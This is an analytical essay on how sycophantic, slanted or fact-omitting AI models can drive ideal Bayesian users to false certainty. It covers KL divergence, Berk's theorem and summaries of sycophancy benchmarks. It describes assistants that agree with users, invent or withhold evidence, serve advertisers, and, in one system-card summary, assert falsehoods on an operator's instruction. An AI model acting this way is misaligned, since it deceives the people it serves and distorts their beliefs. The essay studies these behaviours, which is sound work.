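# Misspecified user models of AI assistants and convergence to false beliefs

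## The question and the probability theory it needs

People who ask an AI assistant a question see only the part of the relevant evidence that the assistant gives them. To draw a conclusion from an answer, a user must therefore make an assumption, usually unspoken, about how the assistant selects that evidence. Statisticians and economists call such an assumption *misspecified* when it rules out the way the assistant actually produces its answers. A user with a misspecified assumption can reason without error and still become certain of something false.

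*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to know whether vaccines are safe. Each day she asks an assistant, which mentions one item from the news. On Monday it mentions a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and on Tuesday a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot. Both items may be true. She treats each as a fair sample of the evidence and shifts her opinion a little, which is the right response if the assistant picks items at random. If it picks items that agree with her, or items that favour one side, the same updating can lead her to a false belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) points out that this can happen without any bias on her part. It is enough that she assumes the assistant samples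 from the true distribution when it does not.

An assistant's *selection rule* is the process by which it decides what to give, out of everything it could give. The *user's model* is the user's assumption about that process. An *impartial* assistant reports a true piece of evidence picked at random. A *naive* user updates flawlessly but is certain that her assistant is impartial. A modest amount of probability theory is enough to tell which mismatches between the user's model and the selection rule are harmless and which are ruinous.

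### Bayes' rule in log odds

Bayes' rule fixes how far a new observation should move a belief. It needs two ingredients: how probable the person thought each hypothesis beforehand (her *prior*), and how probable the observation would be if each hypothesis were true (its *likelihood*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* has a convenient example. Someone knows that a coin lands heads with chance 0.4 or with chance 0.6, and sees it land heads. If she thought the two equally likely, her new probability for the 0.6 coin is

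$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.6.$$

The same step is simpler in odds. She began at 1:1, heads is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely from one coin as from the other, and so her odds are now 1.5:1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For a hypothesis H that is either true (H=1) or false (H=0), and an observation e,

$$\ln\frac{P(H{=}1\mid e)}{P(H{=}0\mid e)} = \ln\frac{P(H{=}1)}{P(H{=}0)} + \ln\frac{P(e\mid H{=}1)}{P(e\mid H{=}0)}.$$

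The new log odds are the old log odds plus the weight of the evidence. Zero means even odds, positive numbers favour H=1 and negative numbers favour H=0. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives an example in which one of two friends, Andrew or Betty, is coming to the airport, and both are equally likely. You see a blue car, which is twice as likely if it is Andrew. It honks, which is four times as likely if it is Betty, and it was there before you, which is twice as likely if it is Betty. Counting in doublings, that is −1 + 2 + 1 = 2 in Betty's favour, which gives odds of 4:1, or a probability of 80%. A clue carries the same weight however confident you already were. Probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 have log odds of minus and plus infinity, so no finite amount of evidence can reach them.

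When an assistant reports a piece of evidence e, the user observes that the assistant *told* her e, and the probability of that depends on both the world and the assistant's rule for selecting what to mention. Chandra and colleagues build this into their updating rule, in which the user multiplies the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis by the probability, according to her own picture of the chatbot, that it would mention that item given the evidence it had. A naive user assumes that every true item is equally likely to be mentioned. The second factor is then the same under both hypotheses and cancels, so she treats the answer as if she had found the evidence herself. Any mistake she makes comes entirely from her assumption about how the chatbot selects items.

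### A running example

Let H=1 mean that some claim is true and H=0 that it is false. Each piece of evidence supports the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The user starts at 50:50 and knows both probabilities. Chandra and colleagues used these probabilities in their simulations, choosing them arbitrarily but aiming for plausible values. The evidence is deliberately weak, so one item settles very little and the result depends on how a long run of answers adds up.

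For a naive user, each supporting answer adds ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, about 0.405, to her log odds, and each opposing answer subtracts the same amount. The total change therefore depends only on the number of supporting answers minus the number of opposing ones.

| Supporting minus opposing answers | Log odds | Probability she gives to H=1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 3 | 1.22 | 77.1% |
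| 6 | 2.43 | 91.9% |
| 11 | 4.46 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 4.87 | 99.2% |

To be 99% sure that the claim is true, she needs log odds of ln 99, about 4.595. Dividing by 0.405 gives 11.3, so she needs at least 12 more supporting answers than opposing ones. Twelve supporting answers in a row would be enough, as would 56 supporting and 44 opposing answers in any order. Likewise, 12 more opposing answers than supporting ones would make her 99% sure that the claim is false.

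### What happens with an impartial assistant

Suppose the claim is true and the assistant impartial. Then 60% of answers support the claim in the long run, and the average change in her log odds per answer is

$$0.6 \times 0.405 - 0.4 \times 0.405 \approx 0.081.$$

This average is the *drift* of her belief. It is positive, so she moves towards the truth, unevenly but without limit.

The figure 0.081 is also an instance of a more general quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts data that come from another. It is the average, over the data that really occur, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the predicted one. When there are only two possible outcomes, and one of them really occurs with probability q while a hypothesis gives it probability p,

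$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With q = 0.6 and p = 0.4 this comes to 0.243 − 0.162 = 0.081. The unit is the *nat*, which simply records that the logarithms are natural ones. The divergence is zero when the prediction is exactly right and positive otherwise. It is tempting to think of it as a distance, but it depends on which of the two is the truth. If a coin is fair and the hypothesis is 0.9, the divergence is 0.511, while a 0.9 coin under the hypothesis that it is fair gives 0.368. (In the running example the two directions happen to agree, because 0.6 and 0.4 are mirror images.)

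The divergence earns its place because it gives the drift for any stream of answers, honest or otherwise. If a share q of the answers really does support the claim, the naive user's log odds change on average by

$$\text{drift} = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,0.4) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,0.6).$$

Her belief moves towards whichever hypothesis predicts the answers better. If the assistant is impartial and the claim is true, q is 0.6 and the last term is zero. The drift is then 0.081 nats per answer, which measures how badly the hypothesis that the claim is false predicts the answers.

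Batista and Griffiths give the argument for any number of hypotheses. After n answers, the log of the user's probability for a hypothesis is her log prior plus the sum of n log likelihoods, up to a constant that all hypotheses share. If the answers come from the true process, the average log likelihood approaches the negative of the *cross-entropy* between the process and the hypothesis. Cross-entropy is KL divergence plus a term that depends only on the process, so both rank hypotheses the same way. In the running example, the cross-entropies are about 0.673 for H=1 and 0.754 for H=0, and the gap is again 0.081. Because the prior is added only once while the gap is added about n times, the probability of a hypothesis goes to 1 if it is the only one that matches the process.

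Each answer raises the net count by 0.2 on average, so she needs an average of about 60 answers to reach 99%. After 100 answers, she will typically have heard about 60 answers for and 40 against, which puts her at 99.97%.

A user can still be unlucky with an impartial assistant. When the claim is true, the chance that opposing answers ever get 12 ahead is (0.4/0.6) to the twelfth power, or about 1 in 130. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of up to 100 rounds for each setting of their model. With an always-impartial chatbot, a very small but nonzero share of users became 99% sure of the falsehood at some point. Such a user's belief still tends to drift towards the truth, and she will return to it if she keeps asking. *False certainty*, meaning a belief that approaches probability one in a false hypothesis, therefore has probability zero here, and the impartial assistant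 serves as the baseline for everything else.

### Uncertainty, poor priors and misspecified models

A user can fall short of the truth in three ways that are easy to confuse. They differ in how much additional answers can help her.

Being uncertain is not a mistake. The user in the running example starts out uncertain, and informative answers resolve her uncertainty. If each piece of evidence had been equally likely under both hypotheses, she would have stayed at 50:50 forever, without coming to believe anything false.

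A poor prior delays her, but evidence can still bring her to the truth. If she begins with only 1% on the true claim and the assistant is impartial, she needs a net 12 supporting answers to get past even odds. She needs a net 23 to be 99% sure of the truth, which takes about 115 answers on average instead of 60. Philosophers have theorems to this effect, known as *merging of opinions* theorems. They show that, under certain conditions, two people with different priors must be certain that shared evidence will bring their opinions together in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the standard complaint that the long run may be too long.

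That complaint applies when someone must act after a single answer. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician whose software predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. Heavy treatment might help this patient if the software learned from patients who had received minimal treatment, but palliative care is kinder if those patients had received the heaviest treatment. The same prediction therefore supports opposite decisions, depending on what the clinician believes about the data behind it. In the paper's simulations of a perfectly rational decision-maker, one badly placed prior was sometimes enough to make outcomes worse than with no software. A poor prior can therefore do serious damage even where more evidence would eventually have corrected it.

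*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) defines a person's model as the set of probability distributions that she thinks might be producing her data. The model is correctly specified if the true distribution is in the set and misspecified if it is not. The naive user's set contains two distributions, one in which 60% of the answers she hears support the claim and one in which 40% do. Suppose the claim is true, but the assistant holds back so much of the favourable evidence that only 30% of its answers support it. Her model is then misspecified, because neither distribution puts the share at 30%. More answers will show the true share more precisely, but she must still interpret them as an unusual sample from one of the two distributions she allows for.

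She gave the truth about the claim a 50% chance, but she ruled out the truth about the assistant, and that makes her belief about the claim less accurate. A poor prior can therefore differ very little from a misspecified model. If a user is 99% sure that her assistant is impartial and spreads the last 1% over the ways it might not be, she can still learn about the real selection rule from the answers, provided that rule is among the ones she considered. If she is 100% sure, no answer can change her mind about the assistant.

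"Gives no probability" needs refining when the possibilities form a continuum, because the harm comes from giving no probability to a whole neighbourhood of the truth. Someone who spreads her belief evenly over every possible bias of a coin gives zero probability to each exact value, including the right one, but she can still learn the bias because she gives positive probability to every small interval around it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, therefore refer to a true distribution that may lie outside the *support* of the prior.

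Misspecification is also hard for the user to detect, because her confidence in her method is no evidence that it works. By a standard theorem of probability, a Bayesian is certain in advance that her beliefs will converge, and a naive user in the running example can also prove that they will converge to the truth. Her proof is valid, but its conclusion holds under the probabilities in her own model. Esponda and Pouzo (2016) stress in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* that such a guarantee need not hold under the real process when the model excludes that process.

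A user with a misspecified model can still arrive at a true belief. If 55% of the answers supported a true claim, the naive user's model would be just as wrong about the assistant, but her drift would be positive and she would end up certain of the truth. Misspecification removes the guarantee that she will converge to the truth, so the direction of her drift has to be calculated.

### Where the question came from

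Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed where a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate when her model excludes the truth. In the 1970s, several economists studied firms and traders with erroneous theories of their surroundings, but without a systematic link to Berk's statistics. Economists made that link in the 2010s, notably in Esponda and Pouzo (2016). In one of that paper's examples, a consumer mistakes a nonlinear price schedule for a linear one. In another, an instructor praises good performances and criticises bad ones, sees the good ones followed by worse and the bad ones by better, and attributes this regression to the mean to his own words. The economists' main addition was to let people's actions shape the data from which they learn. A chatbot that adapts its answers to what the user has just said creates this kind of feedback loop.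 In February 2026, Chandra and colleagues and Batista and Griffiths separately published models of a rational user who talks to such a chatbot.

To analyse a case, we state the assistant's selection rule and what the user assumes that rule to be, then compute what she ends up believing. We rank the possible wrong assumptions by how much harm they do, check whether she would notice her mistake, and choose what the assistant should disclose to prevent it.

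## Describing how the assistant chooses answers and what the user assumes

An assistant's answer can depend on the evidence it has, on what the user has said, and on the aims that its training and instructions give it. Write D for the evidence, u for what the user has said, g for the aims and a for the answer. The selection rule is then a set of probabilities,

$$r(a \mid D, u, g),$$

which gives the chance of every possible answer in every situation. The user's model is a second set of probabilities, r′(a | D, u, g), which she fills in with her own assumptions. She may ignore some of the inputs. If it has never occurred to her that her own words affect the answer, for example, her r′ is the same for every u.

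The user sees a but not D, so she has to average over the evidence that the assistant might have had. The true chance of an answer when hypothesis H holds is

$$P(a \mid H, u, g) = \sum_D P(D \mid H)\, r(a \mid D, u, g),$$

and her version, P′, has r′ in place of r. When she hears a, her log odds change by

$$\ln\frac{P'(a \mid H{=}1, u, g)}{P'(a \mid H{=}0, u, g)}.$$

The true rule therefore controls how often she hears each answer, and her assumed rule controls how far each answer moves her.

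### Two ways to model sycophancy

In the model of Chandra and colleagues, the user starts each round by stating a view, chosen at random according to her belief. A user who is 70% sure of the claim asserts it 70% of the time. The assistant then draws k relevant items (two in the simulations) and responds with one. With probability π, the *sycophancy rate*, it gives the response that most strengthens the view she stated, even if it must misreport an item to do so. Otherwise it responds impartially. In a "factual" version of the model, the assistant can report only true items, but its sycophantic responses still use the one that most supports her view.

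Batista and Griffiths use "sycophantic" in a milder sense. Their sycophantic assistant generates examples at random, as though the user's hypothesis were true. The table shows the difference in the running example, giving the share of answers that support the claim when every answer is sycophantic and the assistant has two items to choose from.

| Selection rule | Claim true, user says "true" | Claim true, user says "false" | Claim false, user says "true" | Claim false, user says "false" |
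|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Agrees, with true items only | 84% | 36% | 64% | 16% |
| Agrees, and invents if necessary | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Generates evidence as if the user were right | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

The figure is 84% because an assistant looking for a true item in favour of the claim fails only when both items go against it, which has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. For a lower π, the percentages are a weighted average of that row and the impartial one, with weight π on the former. For example, if the claim is true and the user says "false", an assistant that invents support for the user's view half the time and is impartial otherwise will favour the claim in 0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 60% = 30% of its answers.

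A naive user reads every answer as if the assistant followed the rule in the top row, so each one moves her log odds by 0.405. Under the two bottom rules, the answers she gets would be the same whether the claim was true or false, so they carry no information about it. Answers from an assistant that uses only true items are informative, but she should weight them differently. If she has said "true", a supporting answer should multiply her odds by 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31, instead of 1.5. An opposing answer should divide them by 2.25, because the assistant gives one only when it has found nothing in the claim's favour.

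An assistant may also favour one conclusion regardless of the user. The *slant rate*, s, is the share of answers it chooses this way. If the assistant is slanted towards "false", the columns for a user who says "false" apply to every user.

### A classification of selection rules

To be naive is to make several assumptions at once, and assistants can violate them separately.

| Selection rule | What the assistant does | Assumption it violates |
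|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the user | Picks support for the view she has stated | She would have heard the same if she had stated the opposite view |
| Favouring a fixed conclusion | Picks support for one side, whatever she says | Each side's evidence has an equal chance of a mention |
| Leaving out contrary facts | Reports true items but drops those against its side | The facts she hears are typical of the facts there are |
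| Inventing support | Reports things that are not so | Every item she hears is true |
| Repeating one source | Presents an old item in new words | Each answer brings new evidence |
| Drawing on memory of the user | Uses views she stated in earlier conversations | Only what she says now can affect the answer |
| Favouring an advertiser | Picks support for a paying company's product | Nobody behind the assistant gains from her conclusion |

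Real cases combine different aims and methods. An assistant may aim to agree with the user, support a fixed conclusion or serve an advertiser, and it can pursue any of these aims by omitting, inventing or repeating information. An advertiser's influence slants answers only on some topics, so a user who checks the assistant on topics nobody has paid to influence will find it impartial and learn nothing about its answers on the sponsored ones.

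Memory adds earlier conversations to u, the record of what the user has said. She may phrase today's question neutrally and still get an answer that fits an opinion she gave last month. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* treats stored memories as a separate cause of sycophancy. Repetition can also mislead her, even if the assistant favours neither side. If three answers all rest on the same supporting item, a naive user counts each as new evidence and moves from 50% to 77% confidence, although the item justifies only 60%.

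### What tests of current assistants have found

Anthropic, which makes Claude, measured sycophancy in ordinary use for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Its researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader judged whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when she did not. Using a single π for a whole assistant is therefore a simplification, because the rate varies with the topic and the user's behavior.

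In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (a developer's report on its tests of a model), Anthropic reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more replies that were excessively discouraging or moralizing. This increase matters here because an assistant that is biased against the user is not impartial either.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, followed in September. The company ran about 4,100 sessions in which one AI model probed another in simulated scenarios and a third model scored the results. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than its predecessors, meaning that it gave less unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Its score for omitting important facts, which Anthropic measured separately, was broadly similar to those of other recent models. Mythos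 5.1 was also more likely than recent Claude models to follow an operator's instruction to assert something it knew to be false, if it judged the harm to be low. A model can therefore agree with users less while still omitting as much as before and being more willing to assert falsehoods for an operator.

Comparisons across companies show wide differences in sycophancy. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the least sycophantic and gave moderate to high scores to Grok 4.20 Reasoning, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Many of the models were more sycophantic about personal conflicts than workplace ones.

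In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 excerpts from the chat histories of 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The share of sycophantic replies ranged from 9.9% for Qwen3.5-9B to 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, so these rates don't describe ordinary conversations. This selection alone has a large effect. Of the original replies, most of them from GPT-4o, 62.2% were sycophantic, compared with 35.5% when the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts.

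### Why a benchmark rate is not π

Chandra and colleagues put π at 50–70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate, citing a benchmark. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions in mathematics and medicine, then challenged their answers with scripted objections. The models changed their answers to match the objection in 58.19% of cases. But they moved from a wrong answer to a right one in 43.52% of all cases, and from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.66%. The researchers call these *progressive* and *regressive* sycophancy, respectively.

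Neither figure estimates the sycophancy rate π, which covers every answer the assistant chooses because it supports the user, even when she is right. The 14.66% excludes cases where she is right. The 58.19% includes them, but it also includes any case where the model reconsidered and corrected a real mistake. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* therefore tests whether a model can accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

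Both figures also describe what happens after an objection. The objections in SycEval escalate as far as a fabricated citation, which is not how most people argue. Anthropic found that users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% on average in other domains. SycEval also records changes of verdict, whereas π in the model concerns which piece of evidence the assistant mentions. An assistant could keep its verdict in every case and still choose its evidence to please the user.

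The exact wording of a test, and even the placement of its instructions, can change how often a model gives in to the user. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that some of SycEval's objections named the answer the user preferred, while others only asked whether the model was sure. They tested three small open models and found that naming an answer made the models follow the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. When they moved an instruction about the reply's format from the objection to the original question, one model gave in 19 points more often and another 7.8 points less often, on the same 36 questions.

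The choice of judge can matter as much. In one condition of *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), a DeepSeek model labelled 6.67% of responses sycophantic, while GPT-4o-mini labelled 35.30% of the same responses sycophantic. The two judges differed on noncommittal replies, particularly on whether failing to contradict a false premise counts as partial agreement.

Sycophancy rates also depend on which questions are included and which behavior is measured. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) includes only questions whose answers the model demonstrably knows, and counts a question toward the rate if at least one of several wrong opinions changes the model's answer. That rate will be higher than the chance that any single opinion changes the answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three benchmarks, which measure different behaviors: changing factual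 answers under pressure, agreeing with opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. A model has no single "sycophancy rate" that covers all three.

A better way to estimate π is to change what the user says and keep everything else the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends such counterfactual user positions, along with questions that have known answers and separate scores for agreement and correctness. *CheatBench* (2026) comes close to this design. It asks a model for the probability of an event, such as a crewed Mars landing by 2040, when the user gives no opinion, expects the event, or doubts it, and measures how far the stated probability moves. It also asks for the odds that the AI bubble will burst, with and without telling the model that the user is about to invest in an AI company. Models gave investors lower odds, as sycophancy would predict. But in an earlier check, every model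 also lowered the odds for users who were betting *against* such companies, so agreement with the user cannot explain the whole shift.

Even with a perfect experiment of this kind, we can't estimate π without a model of the selection rule. Suppose the share of answers supporting the claim is 12 percentage points higher when the user says "true" than when she says "false". In the running example, if the assistant invents its support, the gap is π times 100 points, so π is 12%. If it selects from two true items, the gap is π times 48 points, so π is 25%. If it generates evidence as though she were right, as in Batista and Griffiths's model, the gap is π times 20 points, so π is 60%.

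The borrowed figure does little to weaken the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, which covered values of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. It matters to anyone who wants to make a prediction about a particular product.

Treating the assistant's answers as a mixture of honest and sycophantic ones is also an assumption. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, make a similar assumption to prove that their training method favours honest answers. On their true/false benchmark, the method cut the rate at which the language model changed its answer under pressure from 23% to 4%. If a developer can change the rate this much, an estimate of π applies only to the version of the language model it was measured on.

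### What people think a chatbot does

Users' assumptions are harder to measure than the assistant's choices, because few people have an explicit theory of how an assistant selects its evidence. The Searchlight Institute surveyed Americans about what a tool like ChatGPT does when it answers a question. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 28% that it guesses which words should come next based on learned patterns, and 21% that it follows a script. The second answer is correct, and graduates and frequent AI users were more likely to choose it.

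These beliefs suggest different versions of r′. A database returns the same entry to everyone, so a person who pictures one will probably assume that her own opinion has no effect on the answer. She may also assume that the answer is true, and therefore not made up. A person who imagines a script may also think that everyone gets the same answer, but she can easily suspect that its author slanted it. A person who knows that the system predicts words still knows very little about how it chooses answers, because a word predictor can be impartial, sycophantic or designed to serve an advertiser. Someone can therefore answer the survey question correctly and still be naive.

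Some users suspect that assistants have aims. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of US adults, conducted from 14 to 18 May 2026, in which 65% had used a language model in the past week and 22% of users said they had felt manipulated. Users who have felt manipulated may not expect the next answer to manipulate them, and the figure does not show who they thought was manipulating them or towards what. Neither survey result shows whether people know that an assistant may remember them or carry advertising. For those rows of the classification, an analyst has to try several assumptions about the user and see whether the conclusion depends on them.

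### Choices the analyst has to make

Whether an assistant looks harmless or dangerous can depend on what counts as one answer. Anthropic's 9% is a share of conversations, whereas Moore and colleagues count individual replies. If a typical conversation contains ten replies, 9% of conversations corresponds to about 0.9% of replies when sycophantic replies occur independently, and to 9% when a sycophantic conversation is sycophantic throughout. A reply may also contain several pieces of evidence, so the net 12 supporting items that make a naive user 99% sure can arrive in twelve replies with one item each or four with three each.

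Another modelling choice is whether the assistant has new evidence to present in every round. Chandra and colleagues assume that it does, which suits a topic in the daily news, but many topics have a limited number of relevant facts. The result then depends heavily on whether the user recognises repeats. Suppose there are only ten relevant facts, six for the claim and four against. A user who heard all ten would be 69% sure of the claim. If the assistant leaves out the four contrary facts, she reaches 91.9%, and she stays there if she recognises repeats. If the assistant rephrases the same six facts once more and she takes them for new ones, she reaches 99.2%.

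The analyst must also decide whether the user's wording affects the answer. If it does not, the share of answers that support the claim is fixed, and so is the drift. If it does, the share changes with her belief. For example, an assistant that invents support for her view half the time might support a true claim in 80% of its answers when she says "true" and in 30% when she says "false". If she says "true" with a probability equal to her belief in the claim, as in the model of Chandra and colleagues, the share is 55% when she is 50% sure the claim is true, 75% when she is 90% sure it is true, and 35% when she is 90% sure it is false. The analyst then has to work out the drift separately for each level of belief.

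This makes her phrasing part of the model. A user who always asserts whichever view she finds more likely gets either 80% or 30%. A user who asks a neutral question gives the assistant no view to agree with, so she gets the impartial 60% unless the assistant remembers a view she stated earlier. In their review of earlier work, Mytsyk and colleagues note that rewriting a user's assertion as a neutral question reduced sycophancy in real models more than instructing them not to be sycophantic.

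## Finding the long-run belief when answers do not depend on the user

An assistant that favours one fixed conclusion gives everyone the same mix of answers, whatever they say, so a naive user's belief has constant drift. Berk's theorem extends the calculation from two hypotheses to any number. A Bayesian comes to believe whichever hypothesis best predicts the answers she gets, even if all of them are wrong.

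### Berk's theorem

Suppose the answers are independent draws from a fixed distribution Q. The user considers a set of hypotheses, Θ, and gives each some prior probability. Each hypothesis θ predicts a distribution of answers, Q_θ. The best-fitting hypotheses are the ones with the smallest KL divergence:

$$\Theta_m = \arg\min_{\theta \in \Theta} \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta).$$

Berk showed that all her belief eventually gathers on this set, which he called the *asymptotic carrier*. The modern version in the 2026 chapter by Esponda and Pouzo also gives the speed. Take any closed set C of hypotheses that contains none of the best-fitting ones, and let ρ be the gap between the smallest divergence in C and the smallest divergence overall. After t answers, the probability she gives to C is at most

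$$L\,e^{-t(\rho - \varepsilon_t)},$$

where L is a constant and ε_t shrinks to zero. Her belief in the worse-fitting hypotheses therefore dies out exponentially. If Q is among her hypotheses, its divergence is zero and she learns the truth. If it is not, she becomes just as certain of something else.

The proof is easiest to follow with two hypotheses, the case that *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) uses to explain the idea. Write μ_t for her belief after t answers Y₁, …, Y_t, and divide her log odds by t:

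$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\mu_t(\theta_1)}{\mu_t(\theta_2)} = \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\mu_0(\theta_1)}{\mu_0(\theta_2)} + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln\frac{Q_{\theta_1}(Y_i)}{Q_{\theta_2}(Y_i)}.$$

The term with her prior goes to zero as t grows. By the law of large numbers, the average over the answers converges to her drift, KL(Q‖Q_θ₂) − KL(Q‖Q_θ₁). If θ₁ fits better, the drift is positive, so her log odds for θ₁ grow in proportion to t and her odds grow exponentially.

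When the hypotheses form a continuum, the averages must converge uniformly over all of them, and the prior must give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the best fit. Esponda and Pouzo assume technical conditions that guarantee this, such as predictions that vary continuously with θ. Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters, under further conditions on the prior and the size of the model.

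Those conditions can fail in large models. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which half the points lay exactly on the true line, while the model assumed equal noise everywhere. As data accumulated, Bayesian updating favoured more and more complex curves, even though the model included the true line. When they fixed the model at one large size, belief did reach the best fit, but only after far more data than a correct model would have needed. A user with two hypotheses about a claim does not have this problem.

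Esponda and Pouzo point out that maximum likelihood, the standard non-Bayesian way to fit a model, leads to the same best fit, so the theorem's conclusion also does not depend on Bayesian reasoning.

### How to do the calculation

To find a user's long-run belief:

1. Use the assistant's selection rule to work out how often she really gets each possible answer.
2. Work out how often she would expect each answer under each of her hypotheses.
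3. Compute the KL divergence for each hypothesis, with the real frequencies as the truth.
4. Take the hypothesis with the smallest divergence. The gap between it and the runner-up shows how fast she will become certain.

Esponda and Pouzo give an example with a fair coin. Someone believes that its chance of heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The divergences of these values from the true chance are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511. The divergence is smallest for 0.6, so she becomes certain that the chance is 0.6. Her odds for 0.6 against 0.3, the next closest value, grow by a factor of about 800 every hundred tosses.

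### An assistant that invents evidence for a falsehood

Return to the running example, and suppose that the claim is true but the assistant is slanted towards "false". With probability s it invents an item against the claim, and otherwise it is impartial. Answers against the claim then make up a share

$$s + (1-s) \times 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.6s$$

of the total. The naive user expects this share to be 40% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. Because these two figures lie equally far from 50%, the falsehood becomes the better fit as soon as the real share passes one half, which happens at s = 1/6.

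| Slant rate s | Answers against the claim | Divergence of "true" | Divergence of "false" | What she becomes certain of | Average number of answers to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0 | 0.081 | True | 60 |
| 0.1 | 46% | 0.007 | 0.040 | True | 150 |
| 1/6 | 50% | 0.020 | 0.020 | Neither | – |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.066 | 0.001 | False | 75 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.184 | 0.022 | False | 30 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.916 | 0.511 | False | 12 |

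At s = 0.3, her log odds fall by an average of 0.065 per answer. She needs a total fall of 4.595 to reach 99% certainty, which would take about 71 answers at this rate. The table gives 75 because answers come in whole numbers, so she needs 12 more answers against the claim than for it.

When the slant rate s is above 1/6, the user becomes certain that the claim is false whether or not it is, and she does so faster if it is false. The answers still carry information, because at s = 0.3, 42% of them support the claim if it is true and only 28% if it is false. A user who knew the slant rate could therefore tell the two cases apart.

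The threshold depends on the strength of the evidence. If each real item points the right way with probability p, and the wrong way otherwise, the falsehood becomes the better fit when s exceeds 1 − 1/(2p). For p = 0.9, the assistant has to invent more than 44% of its answers. For p = 0.51, about 2% is enough. A small slant is thus most dangerous on questions where each piece of honest evidence says little. (The threshold is different again for an assistant that may use only true items, and there is no single drift if the user's own statements affect the answers.)

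The slant rate s can vary from day to day. Her log odds depend only on how many answers she has heard on each side, so in this example her long-run belief depends on the long-run average of s. An assistant that is impartial on half of the days and invents half of its answers on the other half has an average slant rate of 0.25, which is enough to make her certain of the falsehood.

Keeping the slant below the threshold protects her only in the long run. At s = 0.1 she will end up certain of the truth, but the chance that answers against the claim at some point outnumber answers for it by 12 is (0.46/0.54)^12, or about 1 in 7, compared with 1 in 130 for an impartial assistant. A slant too weak to cause lasting false certainty can still make many users temporarily 99% sure of a falsehood, and some of them may act on it or stop asking.

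### When two hypotheses fit equally well

At exactly s = 1/6, half the answers support the claim and half oppose it, so the drift is zero. Her belief still does not settle near 50%, because her log odds follow a random walk with equal steps up and down, which eventually passes every level, however high or low. Berk used a coin to show that beliefs need not converge. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, the coin is fair, but the observer thinks its chance of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75. Whatever her prior, her belief swings forever between near-certainty of 0.25 and near-certainty of 0.75.

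Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated how rare moderate beliefs become. In their "fair-coin paradox", a fair coin is tossed repeatedly, and the two hypotheses are that its probability of heads is 0.4 or 0.6, the same numbers as in our tie. The chance that belief lies between 1% and 99% is 27% after 1,000 tosses, 8.8% after 10,000 and 0.9% after a million. If many users talked to such an assistant for long enough, at any given moment about half would be nearly certain of the truth and about half would be nearly certain of the falsehood.

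Each swing can last a long time. About 30% of users who reach 99% certainty on one side will not have returned to even odds after 1,000 more answers. To a user in the middle of such a stretch, the belief looks settled.

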